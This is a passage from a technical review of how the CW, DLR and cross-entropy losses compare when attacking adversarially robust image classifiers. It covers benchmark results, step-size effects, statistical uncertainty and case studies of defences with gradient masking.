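| AutoAttack within 10 points of the original claim | 30 | 60.1 | 58.4 | 59.0 |
| AutoAttack more than 10 points below it | 13 | 39.9 | 28.8 | 24.2 |

Among the 30 models whose claimed robustness held up reasonably well, CW gave the lower robust accuracy on 28. DLR was better only on an MNIST model by Jang and colleagues (2019), by about 0.3 points, and the difference on the remaining model was negligible. Among the other 13 models, DLR was better on seven and CW on three.

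The better choice for an unfamiliar defence depends on how likely its claims are to collapse. CW leads by about 0.6 points in the first group and DLR by about 4.5 in the second, so DLR gives the lower expected robust accuracy if more than roughly one model in eight belongs to the second group. In Croce and Hein's sample, nearly one in three did. That sample was probably unusual, because it covered a period when researchers had no standard test to expose weak defences before publication.

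A tester can also run both losses and keep the lower robust accuracy for each model. This gives an average of 47.9% over the 43 models, compared with 48.53% for DLR alone, but takes twice the computation. Counting an image as misclassified if either loss succeeds on it could only lower the average further.

### Cross-entropy's poor average

Eight of the 43 models also account for most of cross-entropy's poor average. Summed over all 43, robust accuracy is about 235 points higher under cross-entropy than under DLR, and these eight contribute 231 of those points. Five are the models in the table of DLR's largest leads. The others are the CIFAR-10 model by Atzmon and colleagues, an MNIST model by Taghanaki and colleagues (2019) and one of the two CIFAR-10 models by Pang and colleagues (2020). On that Pang model, cross-entropy left 85.58% robust accuracy, while CW and DLR both left less than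 1%.

On the remaining 35 models, average robust accuracy is 52.1% for cross-entropy, 51.4% for CW and 51.9% for DLR. Cross-entropy gave a lower robust accuracy than DLR on at least 19 of the 43 models, and lower than CW on at least 14. It is therefore usually competitive, not consistently five points worse, but it occasionally fails almost completely, which makes it risky as the only loss in a test.

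### How the step size affects the ranking

Croce and Hein conclude that DLR is comparable to CW but fails less severely. They report that, on individual models, CW was up to 21 points worse than DLR and never more than 5 points better. They compared each loss's best result from APGD and six versions of PGD, which shows what each loss can achieve with a well-chosen optimiser. A tester who runs only one optimiser may see much larger gaps.

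The table below compares the losses under one optimiser at a time. Its model counts leave out ties and the three close results under APGD.

| Optimiser | Models where CW is lower | Models where DLR is lower | Average lead | CW's largest lead | DLR's largest lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with momentum, ε/10 | 38 | 4 | CW by 0.7 | 15.8 | 11.8 |
| PGD with momentum, ε/4 | 37 | 5 | CW by 0.05 | 9.8 | 17.1 |
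| PGD with momentum, 2ε | 35 | 6 | DLR by 0.8 | 6.8 | 27.5 |
| APGD | 31 | 8 | DLR by 0.9 | at most 5 | 27.2 |

CW beats DLR on most models regardless of the optimiser, but on average CW does better with small steps and DLR with large ones. PGD without momentum follows the same pattern, with CW ahead by 0.8 points at a step size of ε/10 and DLR ahead by 0.6 points at 2ε.

On the first model by Wang and Zhang, the ranking of the two losses flipped when the step size changed. With momentum and steps of ε/10, robust accuracy was 60.01% under CW and 61.31% under DLR. With steps of 2ε, it fell to 54.51% under CW and 39.16% under DLR, so the drop was about four times as large under DLR.

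The results differ for Atzmon's model. With momentum, CW left robust accuracy between 40 and 41% at all three step sizes, while DLR left it at 56.19% at ε/10, 50.03% at ε/4 and 44.45% at 2ε. Without momentum, the gap at ε/10 widened to 17.1 points.

These results weaken the claim that DLR is the more stable loss. DLR avoids CW's worst failures when the attack starts with large steps, as APGD does, but it has a severe failure of its own with small fixed steps. Its results on the difficult models also depend more on the optimiser than CW's do. Anyone who puts DLR into an existing PGD attack should check the step size or use APGD.

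The median difference across the 43 models is still small, at 0.4 points in CW's favour, for PGD with momentum and steps of ε/4. That version of PGD was most often the best of those with a fixed step size, so the median is a reasonable summary of how the losses compare under ordinary PGD.

### Twenty-nine leading models of 2024

Xie and colleagues took the top ten CIFAR-10 models, eight CIFAR-100 models and eleven ImageNet models from RobustBench. These include vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, and ConvNeXt models, a modern type of convolutional network. Croce and Hein's models were mostly older convolutional networks. Xie and colleagues used the usual budgets for each dataset.

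The averages below are robust accuracies under PGD, in per cent. The last column is the median difference between DLR and CW on individual models, and a positive number means that CW is stronger.

| Dataset | Models | Cross-entropy | CW | DLR | Models where CW beats DLR | Median lead of CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 70.55 | 68.58 | 68.64 | 9 | 0.07 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8 | 41.14 | 38.21 | 38.36 | 8 | 0.07 |
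| ImageNet | 11 | 56.66 | 55.63 | 56.25 | 11 | 0.54 |

On the CIFAR datasets, CW often beats DLR by only a few images out of 10,000. On a CIFAR-100 WideResNet-28-10 by Cui and colleagues (2023), robust accuracy was 40.33% with CW and 40.34% with DLR. The gap is larger on some models, including a CIFAR-10 WideResNet-70-16 by Gowal and colleagues (2021), where CW led by 0.66 percentage points.

CW's lead on ImageNet is larger and more consistent, ranging from 0.41 to 1.26 points. DLR's extra term is one possible reason. With many classes, the second- and third-highest logits may more often be close, which makes DLR less effective at lowering the true class's logit. But the number of classes cannot explain the whole difference, because CW's median lead is the same with 100 classes as with ten.

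CW's lead may also depend on architecture. On CIFAR-100, CW led by 0.48 and 0.35 points on two XCiT models, a kind of vision transformer, but by an average of 0.06 on the six WideResNets. On ImageNet, however, it led by 0.49 to 0.78 points on the ConvNeXt models, which are convolutional, and by 0.41 to 0.51 on the three transformers, so those results do not support a simple division between transformers and convolutional networks.

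Cross-entropy was the weakest loss on all 18 CIFAR models. On ImageNet, it beat DLR on eight of the eleven models and CW on three, one of them by only 0.01 points. Its average robust accuracy on ImageNet is higher than DLR's because of a model by Bai and colleagues (2024) that mixes the outputs of two classifiers. This model's robust accuracy was 67.55% with cross-entropy, 61.05% with DLR and 59.79% with CW. Without it, the averages are 55.57% for cross-entropy, 55.77% for DLR and 55.22% for CW.

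Cross-entropy also did better than DLR and CW on the one ImageNet model in the 2020 comparison, a ResNet-50 by Engstrom and colleagues. APGD left 30.9% robust accuracy with cross-entropy and 32.0% with DLR, with CW in between. This was a single model tested on 1,000 images, so the result is weak evidence by itself. Still, DLR is not a safe replacement for cross-entropy on ImageNet if the aim is the lowest robust accuracy from a single run.

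### Probable misprints and the APGD results

Under PGD, CW did worse than DLR on only one model, and that result may be a misprint. For the CIFAR-10 model WRN-A4, Xie and colleagues list a robust accuracy of 67.87% with CW and 67.16% with DLR. Under APGD, the CW figure is 66.82%, 1.05 points lower. On the other nine CIFAR-10 models, switching from PGD to APGD lowered the CW figure by no more than 0.24 points. If the correct PGD value is 66.87%, CW beats DLR on all 29 models under PGD.

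With APGD, CW gave the lower robust accuracy on 24 models and DLR on four, with one tie. Three of DLR's wins were by 0.03 points or less. The fourth, on ConvNeXt-L, was by 0.44 points, but the DLR figure looks like a misprint. It is 58.15%, the same as the cross-entropy figure beside it and 1.02 points below the DLR figure under PGD. On the other ten ImageNet models, switching from PGD to APGD lowered the DLR figure by at most 0.14 points.

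A third entry, for the ImageNet model Swin-L, is odd but could be genuine. Its CW figure rises from 59.31% with PGD to 59.63% with APGD, while the figure for every other ImageNet model falls. Correcting any of these entries in the expected direction would improve CW's results, so the overall result does not depend on them.

Changing the optimiser does not reverse which loss is stronger on average in this sample, as it did for the 2020 models. APGD and PGD usually give nearly the same result for the same loss, which suggests that these models do not have the kind of gradient masking that made step size so important in the earlier study.

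### Checks with another optimiser and other images

Xie and colleagues repeated the comparison using Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step for each pixel from its past gradients. CW again gave a lower robust accuracy than DLR on all six models tested. The gap was 0.23 to 0.34 percentage points on three CIFAR-10 models and 0.65 to 1.00 on three ImageNet models, larger in each case than with sign steps. But both losses gave weaker attacks with Adam, so the larger gap is not a reason to use Adam.

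They also attacked five ImageNet models on CC1M, a set of one million web images they selected from a larger collection of captioned pictures. These images have no ImageNet labels, so an attack succeeds if it changes the model's original prediction, whether or not it was right. All five models were less robust to CW than to DLR, by 0.09 to 2.3 points.

The direction of this result matches the ImageNet test, but I would put little weight on the exact gaps. Two models in neighbouring rows have the same CW figure, 19.06%, and two in neighbouring rows have the same DLR figure, 20.9%, so one figure in each pair may be a copying error.

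Running times were similar for the three losses. On one ImageNet model, a run took 742 seconds with CW, 700 with DLR and 766 with cross-entropy. AutoAttack took 22,328 seconds, about thirty times as long.

A loss that is weaker on its own can still be useful in a combination of attacks. Xie and colleagues combined their own attack, which uses the margin between probabilities, with PGD on either CW or DLR. Of the ten CIFAR-10 models, six had lower robust accuracy with DLR added, three had lower robust accuracy with CW added, and one was a tie. DLR alone had beaten CW on only one of the ten, the model with the probable misprint.

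The differences were tiny, but DLR succeeded on some images where CW failed. On a CIFAR-10 model that mixes two classifiers, DLR fooled the model on 39 of the images that the other attack had missed and CW on 34, so CW must have failed on at least five of DLR's 39. The loss that works best alone may not be the best one to add to an ensemble.

### How the choice of models shapes the results

The two samples have almost opposite biases. Croce and Hein collected defences from recent papers, including many that nobody had yet tested independently, so failed defences strongly influenced the average. RobustBench ranks models mainly by their robust accuracy under AutoAttack, so a defence that AutoAttack breaks cannot reach the top.

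The 2024 sample excludes the five models that gave DLR its largest leads. Their robust accuracy under AutoAttack was below 37%, while the weakest CIFAR-10 model in the sample had 64.68%. CW could have failed badly on some other recent defence, but the comparison would have left that defence out if AutoAttack succeeded against it.

AutoAttack also includes an attack that uses a targeted version of the DLR loss, which makes the ranking less neutral. A model that resists this attack better than other attacks may rank too high. The effect is probably small, because AutoAttack counts an attempt as successful if any of its four attacks works, but choosing the sample without using either loss would avoid the problem.

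CW won on 28 of the 29 models, but these results are not independent. The models come from only 13 papers, and nine of the eleven ImageNet models come from two of them. Models from one paper often share a training method, so the same loss may do better on them for the same reason. The chance of 28 or more wins in 29 fair coin tosses is about one in 18 million, but that figure assumes independence and so overstates the evidence.

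Counting papers instead of models is more cautious. CW wins on every model from 12 of the 13 papers, and the corresponding chance is about one in 585. This is still strong evidence that CW has a small advantage on this kind of model under PGD. It does not apply to other kinds of defence or to every optimiser, since DLR was ahead with the conjugate-gradient attack of Yamamura and colleagues.

### How much of the difference could be chance

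A robust accuracy measured on n images has a standard error of about

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where p is the share of images that survive the attack. At p = 0.5, the standard error is 0.5 points with 10,000 images and 1.6 points with 1,000. It describes how much the result would vary if someone drew a new set of test images.

These errors look large beside a gap of 0.1 points, but both losses attack the same images, and an image that survives both attacks or neither has no effect on the difference. Let b be the number of images that only CW fools and c the number that only DLR fools. The difference in robust accuracy and its approximate standard error, if the losses are equally strong, are

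$$\frac{b-c}{n}, \qquad \frac{\sqrt{b+c}}{n}$$

On Carmon's model, CW beat DLR by 0.16 points, or 16 images. How convincing that lead is depends on how much the two losses' successes overlap. If CW alone succeeded on 16 images and DLR alone on none, the standard error would be four images and the lead would be clear. If CW alone succeeded on 116 images and DLR alone on 100, the lead would still be 16 images, but the standard error would be nearly 15, making the lead almost meaningless.

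Neither study reports these counts for individual models. A lead of one or two images is uninformative regardless, but a lead of half a percentage point on 10,000 images is harder to dismiss. Consistent small leads across many models are better evidence than a small lead on one model, as long as the models are not closely related.

Random starting points also make the results vary. Yamamura and colleagues independently attacked some of the same models, also using APGD with five runs of 100 steps. On Carmon's model, their results differed from Croce and Hein's by 0.07 points for CW and 0.01 for DLR. On the CIFAR-10 model by Ding and colleagues, the differences were 0.08 and 0.04 points, enough to turn CW's lead of 0.01 points in Croce and Hein's test into a DLR lead of 0.03 in the later one.

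The number of restarts can also favour one loss, because restarts help most when success depends on where the search begins. In the earlier one-pixel example, CW succeeded from about 36% of starting points, so at least one of five random starts would succeed about 89% of the time. A loss that succeeds on the same images from every start would gain nothing from the extra runs. Croce and Hein used five restarts, but Xie and colleagues do not give a number for their PGD and APGD results, so the gaps in the two studies are not directly comparable.

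### One budget and one number of steps

Almost all of these results use one budget per dataset, but the gap between two losses must depend on the budget. The gap is zero at a budget of zero, and it should be close to zero at a budget large enough for both losses to succeed on nearly every image. CW's half-point lead on ImageNet at 4/255 may therefore be smaller or larger at 2/255 or 8/255.

Croce and Hein tested three models at two budgets, but only with cross-entropy and DLR. All three were versions of JEM, a classifier by Grathwohl and colleagues (2020) that is also a generative model and has a random component. Cross-entropy beat DLR by 4.2 to 5.4 points at 8/255 and by 3.5 to 4.8 points at 4/255, even though robust accuracy was more than 30 points higher at the smaller budget.

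The JEM results belong to a separate test of randomised defences, in which cross-entropy beat DLR in all nine comparisons. Croce and Hein explain that maximising cross-entropy also lowers the classifier's confidence in the true class, so the error is more likely to persist when the random component changes. This cannot fully explain the JEM results, because JEM's random component had so little influence that Croce and Hein attacked one version as if it were deterministic and reused the images on the other two. The six JEM comparisons are also not fully independent, because each loss produced only one set of attacked images per budget.

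The number of attack steps also matters. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, attacked 42 pretrained image networks with 10 and then 200 steps of PGD. Of the images that the vision transformer ViT-B/16 originally classified correctly, 60.1% were still classified correctly after 10 steps, but only 8.4% after 200. For another transformer, the share fell by only 2.0 percentage points. Across all 42 networks, the share still classified correctly after 10 steps had essentially no rank correlation (−0.006) with the drop between 10 and 200 steps.

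These were general-purpose networks attacked with very small budgets, mainly under Euclidean distance, and the study did not compare CW with DLR. Results on adversarially trained models usually change much less with extra steps. Even so, a ranking of the losses after 100 steps may not hold after 20 or 1,000, particularly if one loss makes faster progress early in the attack.

Huang and colleagues also found a way to decide which models need longer attacks. They measured how much more 10 steps of PGD reduced the true class's lead than one step did, and divided this by the reduction that a linear approximation predicted. Each network's median ratio had a rank correlation of 0.81 with its drop in survival between 10 and 200 steps. The 11 networks they chose for longer testing using this ratio were all among the 17 that lost at least 20 points, whereas choosing by survival after 10 steps found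 only five of the 17.

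## Case studies: defences on which one of the losses fails

CW and DLR results can differ by more than 20 percentage points on a single defence. One such case shows that a loss can fail, but not how often. The cause of the failure matters more than the size of the gap, because a training method that makes a loss fail on one defence may make it fail on a new defence that uses the same method.

### Training methods behind DLR's largest leads

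Wang and Zhang (2018), in *Bilateral Adversarial Training*, noticed that adversarially trained networks have much smaller gradients than ordinary ones, and guessed that small gradients make a network robust. They therefore changed both the image and the label during training. They moved each image to a random point within the perturbation budget, then one step towards the most probable wrong class. They also moved part of the label weight from the true class to the wrong classes, giving the largest share to the least probable class.

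Suppose the network gives the true class a probability of 0.80 and three wrong classes 0.135, 0.050 and 0.018. With typical settings, the new label is about 0.857 for the true class and 0.0005, 0.048 and 0.095 for the wrong classes, in the same order. The most likely wrong class gets the smallest value, so training pulls the wrong classes' probabilities together. Once they are equal, the rule becomes ordinary label smoothing. On CIFAR-10, the true class then gets 0.5 and each wrong class 0.056.

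Zhang and Wang (2019), in *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks Using Feature Scattering-based Adversarial Training*, generated training images without using labels. They perturbed a whole batch of images in a single step to move its features as far as possible from the original batch's features. They measured this distance by optimal transport, the smallest total distance achievable when matching one set of points to another. They then trained on the perturbed images with a label smoothing of 0.5.

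The 2020 evaluation also includes two related defences. *Imbalanced Gradients* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2020) describes Zhang and Xu's adversarial interpolation as training on perturbed images with adversarial labels. Kim and Wang's method stops perturbing a training image once its loss passes a threshold, such as the loss at which the true class has probability 0.7.

For each loss, the table gives the lowest robust accuracy, in per cent, that Croce and Hein obtained with APGD or any of six versions of PGD.

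| Defence | Original claim | Best CW run | Best DLR run | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Zhang, first model | 58.6 | 52.56 | 38.23 | 29.35 |
| Wang and Zhang, second model | 66.9 | 56.71 | 35.15 | 26.93 |
| Zhang and Xu | 68.7 | 57.87 | 46.72 | 36.45 |
| Kim and Wang | 57.23 | 50.26 | 48.09 | 34.22 |
| Zhang and Wang | 60.6 | 48.59 | 46.57 | 36.64 |

DLR's lead ranges from 2 points to more than 21, but even its best run is 8 to 14 points above AutoAttack.

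The original tests had already shown that the results depended on the loss. The 66.9% claimed for the second bilateral model matches Wang and Zhang's result after 20 steps with cross-entropy, but they measured only 60.3% after 200 steps with CW. Zhang and Wang measured 68.6% after 100 steps with cross-entropy and 60.6% with CW. Since changing the loss lowered this last result by eight points, a third loss may well lower it further.

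Zhang and Wang also attacked their model with adversarial images made on other networks. Accuracy was 89.0% when the images came from an undefended network and 81.6% when they came from a second copy of their own defence. They took this as evidence against a degenerate solution. But transferred attacks are weak, and their failure is little evidence that a better search would also fail.

### One half of the margin can mislead the other

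Ma and colleagues explain these failures by looking separately at the two terms of the CW gradient: $\nabla z_{\max}$, which raises the runner-up's logit, and $-\nabla z_y$, which lowers the true class's. They call the gradients imbalanced when one term is much larger than the other and pushes the attack in a poor direction.

Their illustration has two classes and an input that starts at x = 0 and can move by up to 2 in either direction. With numbers invented to fit it, the logits are (2, 0) at the start, (0, −0.5) at x = 2 and (3, 4) at x = −2, with the true class first. Near the start, the true class's logit falls quickly as x increases, while the runner-up's falls slowly. The CW gradient therefore points to the right, where the margin shrinks from 2 to 0.5 but the label never flips. To reach the adversarial input, the attack has to move left, where the true class's logit rises but the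 runner-up's eventually rises more.

In an image, this conflict can occur separately at every pixel. Ma and colleagues measure it with the gradient imbalance ratio. They take the pixels where the two terms have opposite signs and sort them by which term is larger. Let a be the sum of the absolute CW gradients over the pixels where the runner-up's term is larger, and b the same sum where the true class's term is larger. The ratio is

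$$\mathrm{GIR} = \max\Big(\frac{a}{b}, \frac{b}{a}\Big)$$

For example, suppose the two terms are (+3, −2) at one pixel, (+1, −4) at another and (+2, +2) at a third. The third pixel has no conflict, so it does not count. The others give a = 1 and b = 3, so the ratio is 3. PGD uses only the sign of the sum, so the smaller term at each conflicting pixel does not affect the step.

Several CIFAR-10 defences had much higher ratios than a network with standard adversarial training. Attacks that use one term of the CW loss at a time give more direct evidence. Over 20 steps of PGD, raising only the runner-up's logit caused more misclassifications than using the full CW loss on four defences: adversarial interpolation, feature scattering, Kim and Wang's model and a bilateral model. The full loss did better on the network with standard adversarial training, as expected of an attack that uses more information.

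A high ratio alone does not reliably indicate a weak defence. The MART defence had a higher ratio than Kim and Wang's model, yet its robust accuracy under Ma and colleagues' strongest single untargeted attack was more than 11 points higher. The ratio describes the gradient at one image and can change within a few steps.

### The Margin Decomposition attack

That attack, Margin Decomposition, starts each run from a random point within the budget and takes 100 steps. It changes the loss during the run:

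$$L = \begin{cases} -z_y & \text{steps before the 20th, odd-numbered runs} \\ z_{\max} & \text{steps before the 20th, even-numbered runs} \\ z_{\max} - z_y & \text{remaining steps} \end{cases}$$

The early steps move the image in a direction that steps on the full loss might never take. The later steps use the ordinary CW loss to raise the runner-up's logit above the true class's. In each stage, the step size starts at 2ε and falls towards zero along a cosine curve. The attack keeps the image with the highest loss from all runs.

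The published procedure numbers the runs from 1, so a tester who stops after one run never attacks the runner-up's logit alone. The attack needs at least two runs on these defences because that logit is the more useful term.

Ma and colleagues tested 17 defences. Margin Decomposition gave a lower robust accuracy on every defence than CW, PGD, APGD with DLR and an attack with diversified starting points. On six defences, it was more than 2 percentage points lower than the best of these other attacks. On a bilateral model that is not one of the two in the 2020 evaluation, robust accuracy was 39.39% under Margin Decomposition, 46.36% under DLR and 61.20% under PGD with cross-entropy.

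Much of its very large lead over CW comes from a weak CW attack. For three defences, both studies test the same models and report identical accuracies on unaltered images. The figures are robust accuracies in per cent.

| Defence | CW, Ma and colleagues | Best CW run, Croce and Hein | Margin Decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Xu | 73.12 | 57.87 | 45.07 |
| Zhang and Wang | 69.56 | 48.59 | 42.16 |
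| Kim and Wang | 60.68 | 50.26 | 39.91 |

At least half of Margin Decomposition's apparent gain over CW on each model disappears when the comparison uses the better CW run. On feature scattering, the inventors' own CW attack left 60.6% accuracy, compared with 69.56% in Ma and colleagues' table. Margin Decomposition's remaining lead over CW is still large, at 6 to 13 points. It also beats the best DLR run on all three models, by 1.7, 4.4 and 8.2 points.

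In an ablation on Zhang and Xu's model, the complete attack succeeded on 45.18% of the test images. The rate was 44.53% without the final stage on the full CW loss and 43.17% with the two stages in reverse order. The separate terms therefore account for almost all of the attack's success on this model, and including them matters more than the order of the stages.

More computation with the usual loss was a poor substitute. Ma and colleagues ran PGD on 1,000 test images with 100 restarts of 400 steps each, or 40,000 steps per image. Robust accuracy was still 70.70% for adversarial interpolation and 64.10% for feature scattering. Evidently, the random starting points were rarely in places where the gradient pointed in a useful direction.

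### Label smoothing and the limits of the standard checks

Label smoothing is the best-supported cause of the imbalance. It trains the network to give all wrong classes the same score, and Ma and colleagues expect this to flatten the gradients of those scores. They trained a WideResNet-34-10 with two methods, each with and without label smoothing of 0.5, and measured robust accuracy.

| Training | PGD, cross-entropy | Margin Decomposition |
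|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Ordinary, smoothed labels | 10.86 | 0.00 |
| Adversarial | 45.32 | 44.70 |
| Adversarial, smoothed labels | 51.15 | 44.54 |

With adversarial training, label smoothing raised robust accuracy under PGD by 5.8 points but lowered it very slightly under the stronger attack. The gradient imbalance ratio rose with smoothing in both cases. This is a measured effect of the training method, since the labels were the deliberate change between each pair of networks.

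The result casts doubt on part of Wang and Zhang's evidence. In their ablation, adding a smoothing of 0.5 raised accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack with cross-entropy from 43.4% to 53.3%, and their full label rule raised it to 55.3%. Some of that increase may be real robustness, but smoothing can also weaken this kind of attack without making the model more robust. A Margin Decomposition attack on the versions with and without smoothing would separate the two effects.

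Smoothing is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In the controlled experiment, PGD overestimated the robustness of the smoothed adversarially trained network by 6.6 points compared with Margin Decomposition. On the published defences with the worst imbalance, the difference was 20 to 28 points. Ma and colleagues also blame Kim and Wang's loss threshold and other training methods, but they did not train matched networks with and without these features.

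They stress that these defences pass the usual tests for unhelpful gradients. Iterative attacks beat one-step attacks, and attacks with an unlimited budget succeeded 100% of the time. Transferred attacks did worse than PGD, as did SPSA, a black-box attack that estimates gradients from the network's outputs. For 1,000 images on which PGD had failed, none of the 100,000 random points tested around each image was an adversarial example.

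Square Attack is a stronger black-box attack that needs no gradients. It changes square patches at random and keeps the changes that help. Croce and Hein found that it reduced the robust accuracy of Zhang and Xu's model to 66.88%, while a single run of APGD with cross-entropy reduced it only to 71.40%. For feature scattering, the figures were 59.12% and 64.42%. A black-box attack that beats a white-box one is a classic sign of gradient masking, so the standard check does work here if the black-box attack is strong enough.

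### Two possible reasons for DLR's advantage

The imbalance explains why CW can fail, but not directly why DLR does better. One possible reason is that CW can increase when all the logits shrink together, which doesn't affect DLR. Nobody appears to have recorded whether this happens during failed CW attacks on these defences. Margin Decomposition beats DLR even though its final stage uses the ordinary CW loss, so a loss doesn't have to be unaffected by scale for an attack to succeed. Shrinking logits could still be why CW gets stuck when it starts from an ordinary random point.

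DLR's gradient may be another reason. Label smoothing pushes the wrong classes' logits together. When the leading wrong classes are nearly tied and well behind the true class, DLR puts little weight on lowering the true class's logit. With logits of (2.2, 0.1, 0) and the true class first, that weight is about 1/22 of the weight on raising the runner-up's logit, whereas CW weights the two equally. If the true class's term is the one that steers the attack wrong, DLR therefore behaves a little like the stage of Margin Decomposition that raises only the runner-up's logit.

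If this argument were complete, DLR's lead would be large wherever training smooths the labels. Feature scattering uses a smoothing of 0.5, yet the best DLR run beats the best CW run by only 2 points there. With PGD steps of ε/10 and no momentum, the two losses are almost level, at 55.69% for DLR and 55.98% for CW. The reduced weight on the true class plausibly contributes, but something else must explain why DLR's lead grows to 21 points on the second bilateral model. Recording all three logits along the path of each attack would test both explanations.

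### Defences on which CW does better

On the CIFAR-10 model by Atzmon and colleagues, the best DLR run left 44.45% robust accuracy, while CW left about 40.0%. CW alone was slightly stronger than AutoAttack, which left 40.22%. This is possible because none of the four attacks in AutoAttack runs PGD on the CW loss.

The model's huge logits explain why cross-entropy fails, as dividing them showed, but they cannot explain DLR's weakness, because DLR cancels any common scale. A more plausible cause is DLR's extra term for the third class. In the earlier two-pixel example, that term made the DLR attack start in the wrong direction, and a large second step corrected the mistake. On Atzmon's model, DLR also does much better with large steps than with small ones, while CW does not need large steps. This similarity suggests that the third-class term is the cause, but a proper test would remove that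 term and leave the rest of the attack unchanged.

CW also leads by about 1.6 points with APGD on an MNIST model by Atzmon and colleagues. Both results come from the same training method, so they are weaker evidence of a general pattern than results from two unrelated defences.

Pang and colleagues (2019) built ensembles of three ResNet-20 networks trained to differ from one another. They claimed 34.0% robust accuracy for one version at a perturbation budget of ε = 0.02. APGD reduced this to 3.5% with cross-entropy, 3.8% with CW and between 8% and 9% with DLR. PGD with momentum and a step size of ε/4 reduced it to 5.44%, 5.57% and 12.38%, in the same order. In both tests, DLR left more than twice as many images correctly classified as CW did, but any of the three losses was enough to refute the claim. The cause of DLR's weakness here is unknown.

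### Networks whose output jumps

Some defences make the gradient unreliable, so changing the loss hardly helps. Xiao and colleagues (2020) replaced the usual activation function, which sets negative values to zero, with k-winners-take-all, which keeps the k largest outputs in a layer and sets the rest to zero.

Suppose k is 2 and a layer's outputs are (3.00, 2.01, 2.00, 0.50). The activation passes on (3.00, 2.01, 0, 0). If the third output rises by 0.02, the activation passes on (3.00, 0, 2.02, 0) instead. The gradient at the starting point treats the set of winners as fixed, so it does not reflect this jump. As Tramèr and colleagues explain, such jumps accumulate through the network and leave the attacker with no useful gradient.

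The original paper on one CIFAR-10 model of this kind claimed 52.4% robust accuracy. Croce and Hein measured 32.09% using APGD with CW, 31.27% with DLR and 32.34% with targeted DLR. Square Attack lowered robust accuracy to 20.44% with 5,000 queries per image, and to 8.0% on a sample of 500 images with 10,000 queries and ten restarts.

Instead of abandoning the gradient, an attacker can also estimate it better. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) describes an earlier white-box attack on this defence that did so by averaging, and took 400 PGD steps. Averaging over nearby points can reveal a trend that the gradient at a single point doesn't show. Both methods change how the attack obtains its direction, which matters more here than the choice between CW and DLR.

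However, Square Attack cannot safely replace gradient-based attacks. On the other ensemble by Pang and colleagues, robust accuracy was 88.55% under Square Attack but below 1% under APGD with each of the three losses.

### Networks whose output is random

When a classifier has a random component, an image that fools it once may not fool it the next time. Croce and Hein therefore averaged 20 gradients at each step for most such defences. They then classified the final adversarial images five times and reported the mean accuracy. The figures below are percentages for a perturbation budget of 8/255.

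| Defence | Cross-entropy | DLR | Cross-entropy's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Shi and Osher (2019) | 48.81 | 49.37 | 0.56 |
| Yang and colleagues (2019), with adversarial training | 30.1 | 31.9 | 1.8 |
| Yang and colleagues (2019), without it | 21.5 | 24.3 | 2.8 |
| Grathwohl and colleagues (2020), JEM-0 | 7.19 | 12.63 | 5.44 |

Croce and Hein attribute cross-entropy's advantage to lower confidence in the true class. This could matter here because randomness is less likely to erase a wrong class's lead when that lead is large. Suppose that randomness shifts the lead by a normally distributed amount with a standard deviation of 1. An image with an average lead of 0.1 then fools the classifier about 54% of the time, and one with an average lead of 2 about 98% of the time.

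DLR can stop increasing long before the top wrong class has a safe lead over the true class, because its gradient is zero while the true class ranks third. With a true logit of 0 and wrong-class logits of 0.1 and 0.05, it stops at a lead of 0.1. Cross-entropy continues to rise as the true class's probability falls. CW would also keep widening the lead. Croce and Hein did not run CW on these defences, so their results are not evidence that it shares DLR's problem.

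The need for a confident error does not explain the pattern across the defences well. Cross-entropy's largest lead is on JEM-0, whose randomness has little influence, and its smallest is on a defence where Croce and Hein averaged over the randomness. The need for a confident error may therefore account only for the smaller gaps.

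## Experiments that change the target, the starting point or the loss

At every step, CW and DLR both push the image towards whichever wrong class has the highest logit. If that class cannot overtake the true class within the perturbation budget, the attack may fail even when a lower-ranked class could.

### A runner-up that cannot win

A linear classifier with three classes and a two-pixel image shows the problem. It is made for illustration, with no limits on pixel values apart from the budget. If the attacker changes the pixels by $d_1$ and $d_2$, the logits are

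$$z_1 = 1, \qquad z_2 = 0.1\,(d_1 + d_2), \qquad z_3 = -0.1 - (d_1 + d_2)$$

The first class is the true one, and neither pixel may change by more than 0.6. Raising both pixels by 0.6 lifts the second class only to 0.12, so no allowed change can make the classifier predict that class. Lowering both by 0.6 lifts the third class to 1.1 and changes the predicted label.

At the original image the logits are (1, 0, −0.1), so the second class is the runner-up. The CW gradient is (0.1, 0.1). A CW attack therefore raises both pixels to the edge of the budget, where the logits are (1, 0.12, −1.3), and stays there. A DLR attack ends at the same point. With r at about 0.91, the bracketed term in the DLR gradient is (0.1, 0.1) + 0.91 × (1, 1), or about (1.01, 1.01). Most of this comes from the part that lowers the third class, the only class that could have overtaken the first.

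Cross-entropy succeeds here because it raises both wrong classes. Their probabilities are about 0.216 and 0.196, so the gradient at each pixel is 0.216 × 0.1 − 0.196 × 1, or about −0.17. The attack lowers both pixels, and one step of 0.6 flips the label. But this success depends on the scale of the logits. Multiplying them all by 30 reduces the third class's probability to 5% of the second's, so the gradient becomes proportional to 0.1 − 0.05. This is positive, and cross-entropy ends up in the same corner as CW and DLR.

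A random start can make CW and DLR succeed if the third class is already the runner-up at that point. This happens when $d_1 + d_2$ is below about −0.09, which is true of about 43% of the allowed starting points. With two random starts, the attack would succeed about 67% of the time, and with five, about 94%. It is more reliable to give each wrong class its own run, in which the attacker maximises $z_t - z_y$ for a fixed target t, because the run aimed at the third class succeeds from any start.

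*An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* introduced this remedy, called MultiTargeted, with a similar one-dimensional example. In that example, the CW loss leads to the wrong end of the allowed interval from half of the starting points, so an attack with two restarts succeeds 75% of the time. That rate falls to 25% in a more extreme version, while MultiTargeted always succeeds in both versions.

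To see how common such cases are, the same paper tested PGD on a million random linear classifiers with three classes. When an adversarial input existed, PGD with two restarts found one 96.16% of the time. It always succeeded when both wrong classes were reachable, but only 92.39% of the time when just one was. In larger problems, the success rate also fell as the number of reachable classes shrank. This matters for robust models because a good defence leaves few wrong classes reachable.

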